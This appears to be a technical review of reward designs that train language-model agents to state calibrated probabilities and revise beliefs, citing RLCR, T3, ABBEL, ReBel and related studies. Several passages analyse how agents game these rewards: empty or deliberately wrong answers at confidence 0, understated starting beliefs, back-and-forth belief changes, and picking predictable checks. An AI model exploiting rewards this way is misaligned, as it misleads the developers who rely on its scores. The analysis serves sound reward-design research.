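### Why honesty gets the best score

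The order of the candidates doesn't show how far apart their probabilities are. An agent that gives the three causes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produces the same list as one that gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, but an engineer might renew the credential immediately in the first case and open more logs in the second. To reward stated probabilities, a developer needs a score that the agent can't improve by exaggerating them.

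Penalizing the agent by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages false certainty. Suppose the agent names the lock, which has a 0.6 probability of being right. If it says 0.6, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but if it says 1, its average penalty is only 0.4.

The Brier score squares the distance. If the agent states q and the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

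p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent controls q, which appears only in the first term on the right. That term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest when the agent states its honest probability. In the example, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. A score that favors honest probabilities in this way is called a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

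The second term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that remains even for an honest agent. It is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. An agent that also chooses what to predict can therefore avoid any penalty by proposing a hypothesis it knows is false, such as that the moon caused the failure, and giving it a probability of 0.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by combining the Brier score with the usual reward for a correct answer. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a probability, q, and the reward is

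R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At q = 0.6, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. For an honest agent the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². The lock therefore earns 0.36 on average, the credential 0.09, the deployment 0.01 and the moon 0. The agent does best by naming the likeliest cause and stating its true probability.

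Damani and colleagues prove a general version in which a right answer earns a credit, λ. Any proper scoring rule keeps the incentive for honest probabilities, but not every rule keeps the incentive to answer correctly. Suppose the agent switches to an answer that is slightly more likely to be right. In the few cases where this turns a wrong answer into a right one, the agent gains λ, but its penalty under the scoring rule can increase if the stated probability is low. For the switch to be worthwhile at every stated probability, that increase must never exceed λ. For the Brier score, the increase is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a credit of 1 is enough.

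With half that credit, an agent can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.5p − p(1 − p) = −0.06 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0. No fixed credit is large enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty for a right answer exceeds its penalty for a wrong one by ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. With a credit of 1, honestly naming the lock at 0.6 earns −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by naming the moon.

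The researchers tested this on a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier score, it guessed right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. On trivia questions, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%. The trivia model may not have tried deliberately wrong answers often enough to learn that they were rewarded.

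Removing the correctness reward made even a model that had already learned to answer trivia questions start giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. All of these answers were wrong, so its calibration was perfect.

### Results of RLCR

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and measured expected calibration error. Answers are sorted into ten groups by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean stated probability and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. A model that always says 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. The models in the table were trained on HotPotQA, the trivia questions with missing paragraphs.

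| Training | HotPotQA accuracy (%) | HotPotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Calibration error on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate model for confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate model that learns to predict when the first model's answers are right does nearly as well, but the developer has to train and run two models. When the researchers trained on maths problems, the separate model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than plain RLCR did.

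Training with the RLCR reward lowered calibration error more than reasoning about uncertainty did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability reduced its calibration error on HotPotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with RLCR that skipped the analysis had an error of 0.09.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. A company that lets an agent renew a credential whenever it is at least 85% sure couldn't rely on probabilities that are off by 21 points on average. The method also helped less on familiar questions with the newer Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotPotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

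RLCR scores one answer at a time, so nothing in the reward requires the model's probabilities for competing answers to be consistent. The researchers asked the model each question several times, averaged the probabilities it gave each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The total should not exceed 1, since only one answer could be right. It stayed close to 1 on HotPotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets. RLCR kept the total closer to 1 than training only for correctness did, but the model could still express high confidence in two contradictory explanations.

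### Probabilities for a whole list

Puri and colleagues extend RLCR to the lists produced by Multi-Answer RL. The model gives a probability for each of its K candidates, and the Multi-Brier score averages the squared errors:

(1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)², for i = 1 to K,

where qᵢ is the probability the model states for candidate i, and cᵢ is 1 if that candidate is right and 0 if not. The full reward is the number of right candidates minus this penalty.

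In the failed-job case, the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an expected penalty of (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09)/3 = 0.18. If the agent instead states 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the squared differences from the true probabilities add (0.3² + 0.23² + 0.07²)/3, or about 0.05, which raises the penalty to about 0.23. The agent still does best by listing the most likely causes, because each correct candidate adds a full point while its squared error is divided by three.

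Neither part of the reward depends on the order of the candidates. A list that correctly gives the lock a probability of 0.6 gets the same reward whether the lock is first or last. A program can easily fix this by sorting the candidates by probability before the engineer sees them.

The next table gives the calibration error of the first candidate on the same three tasks as before.

| Training | DDXPlus (diagnosis) | HotPotQA (trivia) | MBPP (programming) |
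|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| List, number correct only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| List, with Multi-Brier score | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Adding the Multi-Brier score improved calibration on every task, and on diagnosis the first candidate's probabilities became almost perfectly calibrated. The researchers also used the probabilities to predict how often a list would contain at least one right answer, and on diagnosis the error in this prediction fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

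Training was much less successful on trivia. The list model tended to give its three candidates probabilities that added up to 1, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. It should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. The reward penalises this error, but Puri and colleagues suggest that the model didn't explore enough during training to correct it. The same pattern appears in a published diagnosis example, where the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30, which add up to 1 even though several diagnoses can be correct for the same patient in that dataset.

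On diagnosis, the first answer was correct 55% of the time with single-answer RLCR but only 43% with the list version. This gap is wider than the one between the two methods without probabilities (50% and 42%). On the other tasks, the list version's first answer was more accurate than single-answer RLCR's, slightly on trivia and by a lot on programming.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Trained models can behave almost like the agent that states the same calibrated probabilities every night without reading a log. The Brier score helps detect this. If a model is right 43% of the time and always says 0.43, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.43 × 0.57, or about 0.245. The list model's first diagnoses were right 43% of the time, and their Brier score was 0.24. Despite near-perfect calibration, its probabilities were therefore hardly more useful than saying 0.43 every time.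 A doctor could trust them on average but would learn little about which patients' diagnoses were doubtful.

Single-answer RLCR did somewhat better on trivia, with a Brier score of 0.21. Always stating the average accuracy of 62% would score about 0.235, so doing that alone could account for most of the improvement over ordinary training, which scored 0.37. But the model did learn something about individual questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a 69% chance of having a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% if the probabilities carried no information.

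In another version, Damani and colleagues started with a model trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to the part of the response where the model discussed and stated its confidence. This prevented the collapse into empty answers. The calibration error was 0.08, which by itself would make the model seem nearly as good as RLCR, but the chance that a right answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one was only 0.53.

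A model can also look well calibrated by coincidence. The model trained only for correctness stated probabilities between 85% and 100% on every dataset. These matched its accuracy of about 90% on CommonsenseQA but made it badly overconfident on harder questions.

### The hypothesis that isn't on the list

Calibration is an even weaker check for causes the agent never thought of. Suppose a full disk causes 20% of the failures and the agent doesn't know this. The true probabilities of its three listed causes are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, but the agent still states 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Multi-Brier penalty for this mistake is only (0.12² + 0.06² + 0.02²)/3, or about 0.006, because the missing 20% is spread over three candidates.

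The reward for right candidates gives the agent a much stronger reason to find the disk. Replacing the deployment with the disk would raise the expected number of right candidates by 0.12, about twenty times the calibration penalty. But training can reward the agent for listing the disk only if it does so in at least some attempts.

A developer could also treat the true cause as having a stated probability of 0 whenever it isn't on the list. This would add a penalty of 1, before any averaging, on the nights when the disk is full. An agent that still couldn't name the disk could reduce its penalty only slightly, by lowering its other probabilities to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The engineer would then see that the probabilities total 0.8 and know that the list might be incomplete, but wouldn't know to check the disk.

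## Rewarding belief revision when new evidence arrives

The Brier score and the other rewards described so far apply to a list of hypotheses at one moment. But an agent's probabilities should usually change as it investigates, such as after it reads a log. To reward good revision, a developer needs a standard for how far each probability should move.

### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

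P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ).

P(H) is the prior, and P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses.

Suppose the agent finds an authentication error in the failed job's log, which is weaker evidence than the refused login in the earlier example. The error appears in 10% of failures caused by a database lock, 80% of those caused by an expired credential, and 10% of those caused by a faulty deployment. Multiplying by the priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.01, which add up to 0.31. Dividing each by that total gives revised probabilities of 0.19 for the lock, 0.77 for the credential and 0.03 for the deployment.

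The lock is still six times as likely as the deployment, because the error is equally likely under both. An agent that ruled out the lock but kept the deployment at 0.1 would have made a mistake, even though it correctly ranked the credential first.

### Paying for a rise in the probability of the truth

The simplest reward for a step is the rise in the log probability of the true hypothesis:

rₜ = ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁,

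where bₜ is the probability the agent gives the true hypothesis after step t. If the credential had expired, reading the log earns ln 0.77 − ln 0.30 = 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Over a whole investigation, every belief except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards add up to

(ln b₁ − ln b₀) + (ln b₂ − ln b₁) + … + (ln b_T − ln b_T₋₁) = ln b_T − ln b₀.

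If a further check raises the agent's belief in the credential hypothesis to 0.95, that step earns 0.20, bringing the total to 1.15, which equals ln 0.95 − ln 0.30. The intermediate beliefs cancel out, so the agent can't earn more by lowering its belief and raising it again, but the total also gives it no reason to report those beliefs honestly.

The total reward still depends on the starting belief, so an agent that reports its own can gain by understating it. Without knowing which cause is true, it can begin by giving all three a probability of 0.01 and leaving 0.97 for "something else". If it then states the correct probabilities after reading the log, it scores 4.35 instead of 0.95 for raising the credential's probability. A developer can prevent this by fixing the starting probabilities. The total is then the logarithmic score of the final belief plus a constant, so the agent does best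 by reporting its final belief honestly.

A single step's reward also depends on luck. On one lock night in ten, the authentication error appears anyway. An agent that follows Bayes' rule then lowers the lock's probability from 0.6 to 0.19 and receives −1.13, even though its revision was correct. On the other nine nights, the error doesn't appear, so the agent raises the probability to 0.78 and receives 0.27. The average reward over lock nights is still positive, at about 0.13, but training needs many cases to average out the luck.

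### The step reward in training

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models with this reward on 20 Questions. The model asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and another model answers. After each answer, the researchers read the probability of the secret word directly from the questioner's network. The questioner never states this probability, so it can't just announce a low starting belief.

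The reward for a turn combines the result of the game, a penalty for repetition and for using many turns, and 0.1 times the rise in log probability. Training then compares each turn with the same turn in 15 other attempts. The researchers started from two small open-weight models that had already practised on example games.

| Success at 20 Questions (%) | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
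|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Reward for the result | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| Result plus belief rise | 24.8 | 33.7 |

The weighting mattered. At 0.5 or more, the belief reward overwhelmed the reward for winning, and training collapsed.

These gains may come more from better questioning than from better belief revision. The model writes only questions, so training mainly reinforces those that led to a rise in measured belief. The smaller model won far more often after training, but its measured beliefs grew at about the same rate as before.

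Auzina and colleagues also counted every fall in belief as zero, because large negative rewards made training unstable. This removes the protection against moving back and forth. If belief in the credential rises from 0.30 to 0.77, falls back to 0.30 and rises to 0.77 again, the total reward is 0.95 under the original formula, but 1.90 if the fall counts as zero. An agent that states its own probabilities could easily exploit this. Doing so is harder when the probabilities come from inside the network, and the penalty for extra turns also discourages it.

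Other methods keep the negative part. *TRACE* (2026) gives a tool call negative credit if its result makes the correct answer less predictable. *TreeHCA* (2026) also measures the change in the correct answer's log probability, and uses a fall as a reason to return to the point before that turn and try other actions. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) uses a Bayesian update to divide the final reward among an agent's turns, not to grade what the agent believes about the task.

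### Scoring every stated belief

A developer can instead apply a proper scoring rule to each belief separately. One such rule is the average squared error over the three causes, as in the Multi-Brier score. If the credential had expired, honest beliefs incur a penalty of 0.29 before the agent reads the log and 0.03 afterwards. The penalties at different steps don't cancel, so the agent does best in expectation by reporting its honest beliefs at every step. An agent that starts by stating 0.01 for each cause raises its expected opening penalty from 0.18 to 0.33, and a better score later doesn't offset the increase.

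The number of beliefs an agent reports can still distort the reward. Adding up the penalties favours an agent that stops early, while averaging them favours one that keeps restating a conclusion it is already sure of. Scoring the agent's beliefs at fixed points in the investigation would avoid both problems.

Separate scores are also less useful for deciding which action helped. An agent that happens to start with a high probability for the true cause scores well at every step, even if it learns nothing. The rise in log probability shows at which step the agent made progress. A developer might therefore use that rise to reward actions, and use a proper scoring rule to reward the stated probabilities.

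### Why change itself should earn nothing

Most models in AbductionBench kept their first answer as evidence arrived, and most traces from AI scientist agents contained no revised hypothesis. A developer might therefore be tempted to reward every change of mind.

But a well-calibrated agent can't expect new evidence to raise or lower its belief on average. Before reading the log, the agent has a 31% chance of finding the authentication error, which would raise the probability of the credential hypothesis to 0.77, and a 69% chance of not finding it, which would lower the probability to 0.09. The average is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09 = 0.30, the same as the starting probability. If the agent expected the log to leave the hypothesis at 0.5 on average, its probability should already have been 0.5.

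An agent should sometimes leave its probabilities unchanged, for example at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after checking again that the output file is missing. Rewarding the size of the change would encourage the agent to revise them anyway. It would also favour jumping to 0.99 after the authentication error, when the evidence supports only 0.77. An agent needs to respond to strong evidence and ignore irrelevant evidence, and a count of revisions includes responses to both.

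### Ending episodes when beliefs go wrong

An agent might read the login records, which is a good step, then spend ten turns rereading the same file and give the wrong answer. Training with an outcome reward may then discourage the good step along with the useless ones. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) addresses this with a method called T3. T3 detects when the agent's beliefs have stopped improving and ends the training episode there, so that later useless steps can't reduce the credit for earlier good ones. It doesn't reward the beliefs themselves.

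The theory behind it measures the agent's distance from the truth as −ln b, where b is the probability the agent gives the true hypothesis. Zou and colleagues assume that a model's updating errors grow with this distance. They prove that, under this assumption, an agent far enough from the truth can no longer expect to make progress. They checked the assumption on more than 150,000 updates in one task, but chose the region to check for the pattern after seeing where large errors occurred.

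In practice, nobody can observe an agent's exact belief, so T3 uses a different warning sign for each task. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with T3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under three reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Task | T3 cuts the episode when | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hidden logic circuits | Three turns in a row eliminate no candidate | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
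| Guess a number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Explain a strange story | Five questions in a row get the answer "unknown" | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Estimate a user's film preferences | The estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film | The same | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

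The largest gain was 41 points, on film recommendation. Much of it came from preventing failed training. The model scored 27.7 on that task before any training, and all three algorithms lowered its score when used without T3. The paper's claim that every trained version substantially beat the untrained model is therefore wrong for this task. Several of the smaller gains could be chance, since most of the test sets contain about 300 problems.

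Shortening episodes also accounts for some of the benefit. On the circuit task with PPO, giving each episode a 10% chance of ending at every turn raised the score from 61.7 to 69.0, nearly half of T3's improvement. With a 50% chance, the score fell to 13.2. On film preferences, the best random rule reached 44.7, compared with 49.0 for T3. Detecting stalled beliefs therefore seems to help beyond shortening episodes, at least on these two tasks.

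T3's rule for film preferences uses the true preferences, which a developer may not have. The researchers also tried cutting episodes when the agent's own estimate almost stopped changing. This scored between 44.3 and 50.7 depending on the threshold, and the better settings roughly matched the original rule. But an agent that has found the right answer should also stop changing its estimate, so if a cut episode earns nothing, the rule could teach the agent to keep making needless revisions.

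### Making the agent act from a written belief

A grader can mark an agent's written belief, but the agent may not act on what it wrote. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by deleting the history. At each step, the model reads its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief in ordinary language. The program then calls the model again to choose an action, showing it only the task instructions and the new belief.

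Without extra training, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well this way as with the full history on most of six tasks. Two DeepSeek models generally did worse. Mistakes carried over from one belief to the next, and some beliefs included events that had never happened. Sometimes, when a customer answered "I'm not sure", the agent left its belief unchanged and asked the same question again. Leaving the probabilities unchanged may have been correct, but the agent also needed to record that it had already asked.

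Lidayan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write better beliefs. One task was Combination Lock, in which the model guesses a three-character code and learns which characters are right, misplaced or absent. The grading works as follows:

1. The model plays a game and writes a belief at every step.
2. For each belief, it writes an alternative from the same information.
3. A program works out exactly which codes remain possible, and another model translates each written belief into a form the program can compare.
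4. A belief that matches the program's answer earns 1, and any other earns 0.
5. Training favours the better of the two beliefs. If both get the same mark, that pair teaches nothing.

The researchers kept these marks separate from the reward for winning. If each correct belief had added a point to the game's reward, the model could have earned more by taking longer to find the code. They also stopped grading a game after its first wrong belief, since later errors might only repeat it.

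The model trained with belief grading beat one that could read the full history by about 20% on codes made from characters it hadn't trained on. The grader needs only the rules and the feedback so far, not the secret code. In the failed-job case, a program with the right likelihoods could give full marks for 0.19, 0.77 and 0.03 without being given the true cause. It would give the same marks on a night when the authentication error was misleading, whereas the log-probability reward would change.

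Few real tasks come with exact likelihoods. In a programming task where the model asks a simulated user what a program should do, the researchers graded each new belief more loosely, by the log probability that the model would assign to the user's latest reply after reading the old belief, the question and the new belief. This grade rewards preserving information from the reply more than drawing the right conclusion from it, so an agent could write "the log contains an authentication error", leave the lock hypothesis at 0.6, and still score well.

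| Hidden tests passed (%) | After 50 training steps | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Written belief, no grading | 38.4 | 46.6 |
| Written belief, with grading | 45.6 | 45.8 |

Grading sped up early learning, but its advantage had disappeared by step 100. The researchers ran each belief version only twice and the full-history version once, so small differences in the table mean little.

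### Checking beliefs against later observations

An agent can also test its beliefs against what it sees next. ReBel, a method from Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, represents a belief as a set of statements that the agent marks true or false, such as "the key is in the box". After the agent acts, a program checks whichever statements the new observation can settle. The reward is

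number of checkable statements that match the observation / number of checkable statements.

If the agent opens the box and finds it empty, the statement about the key counts against the agent. If nothing can be checked, the step gets no consistency reward. The program also keeps a list of unchecked statements, and when a later observation settles one, the reward goes to the step where the agent made that statement.

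ReBel also groups steps that share a belief across different attempts and compares how well their actions turned out. This helps separate a poor action from a mistaken belief, because the actions in a group start from the same assumptions.

Tang and colleagues used ReBel to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The trained model succeeded on 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for ordinary GRPO and 86.7% for the best other method. On WebShop it succeeded on 75.1%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO and 67.4% for the best other method. ReBel started from a model already trained on several hundred expert examples, but that model succeeded on only 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks before reinforcement learning, so the examples alone don't explain the result.

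The consistency reward may not explain much of it either. The researchers added ReBel's parts one at a time and tested each version on 128 ALFWorld tasks.

| Version | Success on ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, after the same expert examples | 60.9 |
| With written beliefs | 78.1 |
| With grouping by belief | 93.0 |
| With the consistency reward | 96.9 |

The last step, from 93.0% to 96.9%, is a difference of five tasks. Full ReBel's results varied by about as much between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The experiment supports writing beliefs down and comparing actions within them, but it provides little evidence about whether rewarding accurate beliefs helps.

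The reward also treats beliefs as either true or false, so an agent comparing hypotheses can't give one a probability of 0.6. If it marks "a lock blocked the job" as true for good reasons and this proves false, it loses as much as an agent that had no grounds for the belief. And because the agent chooses its next action, it can raise its reward by making observations it can already predict. For example, it might confirm that the output file is missing rather than open the login records, which could contradict its beliefs. Asking for probabilities and applying the Brier score would let the agent express uncertainty and lose less when a tentative belief proves false, but it would still have a reason to prefer predictable checks.

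### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

When a program can carry out Bayes' rule, a model can learn by copying it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers.

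One copy of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of a program that updates its beliefs about the user with Bayes' rule. Another learned from the user's actual choices. On new users, the first copy agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the second did so 69% of the time. The original model agreed about a third of the time, as random guessing would.

Training on correct answers worked less well because they contain information the model couldn't have had. In the failed-job case, suppose the log shows an authentication error on a night when the lock is actually to blame. The true-answer label is "lock", while the Bayesian label is "credential", which is the better answer given the evidence. Bayesian labels remove this noise, though with enough examples it would average out, and training on true answers should lead to much the same probabilities. The comparison also favours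 the copy trained on the program's answers, since it measures agreement with the program and not with the user.

To see whether the imitation went deeper than the recommendations, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read beliefs about the user from the models' internal activations. Before the final round, the Bayes-trained copy's decoded beliefs were closer to the program's than the other copy's were, with a divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.40 (0 is a perfect match). When the Bayes-trained copy disagreed with the program, it also tended to favour the program's second choice over its last. Transferring its internal beliefs into the other copy improved that copy's recommendations, but not to the same level, so the Bayes-trained copy seems to have learned both better beliefs and a better way of using them.

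A model trained by imitation is only as good as its teacher. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compares Bayesian teachers with Llama-3.1-70B, which succeeded in only 0.2% of circuit puzzles and 7.8% of film recommendation tasks. Students trained on Llama's dialogues had the lowest prediction errors because Llama was the most predictable teacher. A developer who judged the training by how closely each student copied its teacher would have wrongly picked a student trained on Llama's dialogues.

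### Comparing updates with those of clinicians

Medicine uses the script concordance test to assess belief revision without requiring exact probabilities. The examinee reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then marks how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same question. The score for an answer is normally the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If nine clinicians choose +1, four choose +2 and two choose 0, an examinee gets 1 for choosing +1, 0.44 for +2 and 0.22 for 0.

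A language model could take a script concordance test, and its score could serve as a reward. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance* (Hudon, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studied tests that AI writes and students take, so it didn't measure how well a model revises its own beliefs.

The scale would also need a careful definition, because experts could apply it differently. The authentication error divides the probabilities of both the lock and the deployment by about three, but the lock's probability falls by 41 percentage points and the deployment's by only 7. An expert who judges by ratio might mark both changes as −1, while one who judges by percentage points might mark them −2 and 0. The experts can also all make the same mistake, and a model trained on their answers would learn it.

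### When nobody knows the answer

The methods compare beliefs with different things, and only some of them need the true answer.

| Feedback on beliefs | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Rise in log probability | The true answer |
| Proper scoring rule | The true answer |
| T3 for circuits and numbers | The rules of the task and the feedback so far |
| T3 for film preferences | The true preferences, or a record of the agent's estimates |
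| Belief grading in Combination Lock | The exact set of remaining possibilities |
| Belief grading in the programming task | The latest observation |
| ReBel's consistency reward | Later observations and a way to check statements against them |
| Bayesian imitation | Priors and likelihoods |
| Script concordance | A panel of experts |

The table covers only the feedback on beliefs. T3, ABBEL and ReBel also rewarded the final result in their reinforcement learning experiments, so none of them shows that an agent can learn to revise its beliefs well when no result is ever available.

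When the result arrives late, an agent can still state its probabilities at each step, and the developer can score them weeks later, once engineers have established the cause. This works for problems with credentials or locks, but less well for scientific questions that may stay open for years.

Until then, a developer can still look for predictable movements in an agent's probabilities across many cases. The agent is probably overreacting to evidence if its probabilities tend to fall back after a large rise, and probably reacting too little at first if one rise tends to lead to another. This check requires only the agent's own record, but it can't be the whole reward, because an agent that never changes its probabilities would pass.

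## Rewarding tests that tell hypotheses apart

Even an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly learns nothing from a test that would come out the same whichever hypothesis is true. Checking again that the failed job's output file is missing is one such test. Developers can also reward an agent for choosing tests that tell the hypotheses apart.

### How much a test is expected to reveal

A discriminating test is one whose expected result differs between competing hypotheses. For example, reading the job's log separates a credential failure from the other two causes, because an authentication error appears in 80% of credential failures and 10% of the others.

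Expected information gain measures how much a test should reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and 1.58 bits when three causes are equally likely. For the log, the calculation goes like this:

1. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent starts with 1.30 bits of uncertainty.
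2. It has a 31% chance of finding the error, which would leave 0.90 bits.
3. It has a 69% chance of finding no error, which would leave 0.97 bits.
4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.31 × 0.90 + 0.69 × 0.97 = 0.95 bits, so the agent can expect the log to remove about 0.35 bits.

The login records from the earlier example have a higher gain, 0.53 bits, because a refused login is rarer when the credential is fine. Checking the output file again has a gain of zero. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) divides the gain by the current uncertainty, which would give 27% for the log and 41% for the login records.

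The expected gain doesn't depend on which result a test happens to return, unlike the rise in log probability that Auzina and colleagues rewarded. Opening the log has an expected gain of 0.35 bits even on a lock night when a misleading authentication error appears.

But the measure ignores what a test costs and how much depends on the answer. A biopsy and a blood test with the same expected gain earn the same reward unless the developer subtracts each test's cost from its reward. Using the measure also requires knowing how likely each result is under each hypothesis, which may be the hardest part.

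### Repairing a system without finding the fault

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents choose and use tests in simulated gene networks. Each network has 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. The researchers plant one fault, which locks a gene at high or low activity or leaves a signal permanently on. The gene names are invented, so an agent can't look anything up. The agent can run 31 experiments, enough to disturb every gene once, and sees how the traits respond. It must commit to a diagnosis before it tries a repair, so it can't use a successful repair to revise the diagnosis.

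The table gives average scores on 20 networks of medium difficulty. A diagnosis that names the right component but the wrong kind of fault gets half credit. The repair score is the share of abnormal traits that return to the healthy range.

| Model | Diagnosis (%) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20 | 90 |
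| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 10 |
| No repair attempted | – | 15 |

Every model repaired better than it diagnosed, although this means little for GPT-4o, whose repairs scored lower than making no repair at all. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because an agent can compensate for the fault by adjusting a gene further down the network. An outcome reward based on the repair would give Claude Opus 4.6 full marks on all 20 networks.

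More experiments didn't lead to better diagnoses. Sessions with more experiments than their model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. The evidence needed to identify the fault was usually available. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault and every available experiment in 60 networks. In 14, only the true fault fitted the initial readings. In 39, other faults also fitted, but some experiment could distinguish them from the true one. In the remaining seven, at least one other fault would have produced the same results as the true one in every experiment.

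Agents made the correct diagnosis in about 30% of sessions in both of the first two groups. For the 14 unambiguous networks, any wrong diagnosis conflicts with readings the agent had before its first experiment, yet agents gave a wrong diagnosis about 69% of the time. To notice the conflict, they would have had to work out what their diagnosis predicted.

### Finding the evidence and not using it

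The researchers next looked at 43 networks with at least one rival fault that an experiment could rule out. They counted an experiment as discriminating if some trait's predicted values under the true fault and a rival differed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 6,596 experiments that agents ran before committing to a diagnosis, 24.1% were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis, but its diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions.

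The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because if one experiment in five discriminates, an agent that picks 18 at random has a 98% chance of running at least one that does. A single discriminating result also may not be enough to single out one hypothesis, since in 15 of the 39 resolvable networks no one experiment rules out every rival. Still, agents had plenty of time to follow up, as they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating one.

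In one session, the agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would, but no difference was large enough to be decisive. Fourteen experiments later, the agent blamed G008 anyway. It then ran an experiment that should have given a reading of 0.79 if its diagnosis was right. The reading was 0.60, though the agent's repair worked.

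Agents correctly diagnosed the true cause in 71% of sessions when they pushed it both up and down, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. They never diagnosed a component they hadn't disturbed. The same order held for all seven models.

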